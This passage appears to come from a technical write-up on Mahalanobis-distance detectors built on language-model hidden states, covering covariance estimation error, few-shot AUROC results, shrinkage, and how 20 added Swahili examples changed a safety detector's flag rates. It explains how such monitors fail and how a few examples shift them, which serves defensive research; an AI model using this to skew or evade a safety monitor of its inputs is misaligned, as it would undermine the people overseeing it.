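$$\text{average squared distance of new familiar texts}=\frac{d}{1-\gamma},\qquad \text{signal kept}=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$$

The signal is how far a fixed shift raises the squared distance, in standard deviations of the distances of familiar texts. Estimation error multiplies the shift's contribution by $1/(1-\gamma)$, but multiplies the standard deviation by $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, so the shift stands out less. With 4,096 dimensions, the results are:

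| Training examples | Average squared distance, new familiar texts | Signal kept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 22,700 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 77% |
| 50,000 | 4,500 | 96% |

With 768 dimensions, 5,000 examples would keep 92 percent of the signal. In the wider model, a layer with twice the signal would not make up for having 5,000 examples instead of 50,000. A comparison of layers that uses a poorly estimated covariance may therefore reflect errors in the estimate more than differences between the layers.

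Liu and colleagues show what happens with very little data. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a few examples per class and fitted the detector on equally few. The AUROCs were:

| Examples per class | SST-2, Mahalanobis | SST-2, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.954 | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.973 | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.937 | 0.968 |
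| All | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.964 |

With one example per class, every example is its own class mean, so all deviations are zero and so is the covariance matrix. Cosine distance still works because it doesn't need a covariance matrix.

The Mahalanobis distance can work well even when the covariance matrix has no inverse. Liu and colleagues fitted their scores on validation sets, and the standard SST-2 validation set has only 872 sentences. That would leave more than 3,000 directions with no measured variance, yet the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.991 without fine-tuning. In such cases, the result depends on how the program handles those directions. A pseudo-inverse ignores them, while adding a small constant to every variance makes any deviation along them count heavily. Papers should report which method they used, along with the layer.

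Shrinkage, described in the first section, keeps every direction and gives each one some variance. A diagonal covariance, which Min and colleagues use with 200 examples, requires estimating only 4,096 variances but ignores correlations. In the earlier example of two scores with a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the correlation would lower the distance of the unusual pair from 4.7 to 2.1.

Keeping only the $k$ directions of greatest variance also makes estimation easier, but it can discard the nearly empty directions where Podolskiy and colleagues found much of the signal. A compromise is to measure the $k$ main directions separately and treat all the others as having the same variance:

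$$s(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\frac{1}{\bar\lambda}\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}y_i^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation along direction $i$, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance of the remaining directions. Reducing the dimension doesn't help if the vector is unsuitable. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied a reduced-dimension distance to mean-pooled answers, and it did about as badly as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

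Scoring each token separately provides more data, since 1,000 answers of 50 tokens contain 50,000 vectors. Tokens from the same answer are correlated, so these vectors provide less information than 50,000 independent examples would.

A few well-chosen examples can also change the covariance a great deal. The combined detector of Feng and colleagues flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the data for the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 7.6 percent and still caught 44.8 percent of the unsafe conversations. If a share $p$ of the training examples deviates by $\delta$ along a direction where the others have variance $v$, a new text with the same deviation adds

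$$\frac{(1-p)^2\delta^2}{v+p(1-p)\delta^2}<\frac{1-p}{p}$$

to the squared distance. With 20 such examples among 20,000, the contribution stays below 999 however large the deviation is. Without them, it has no upper limit.
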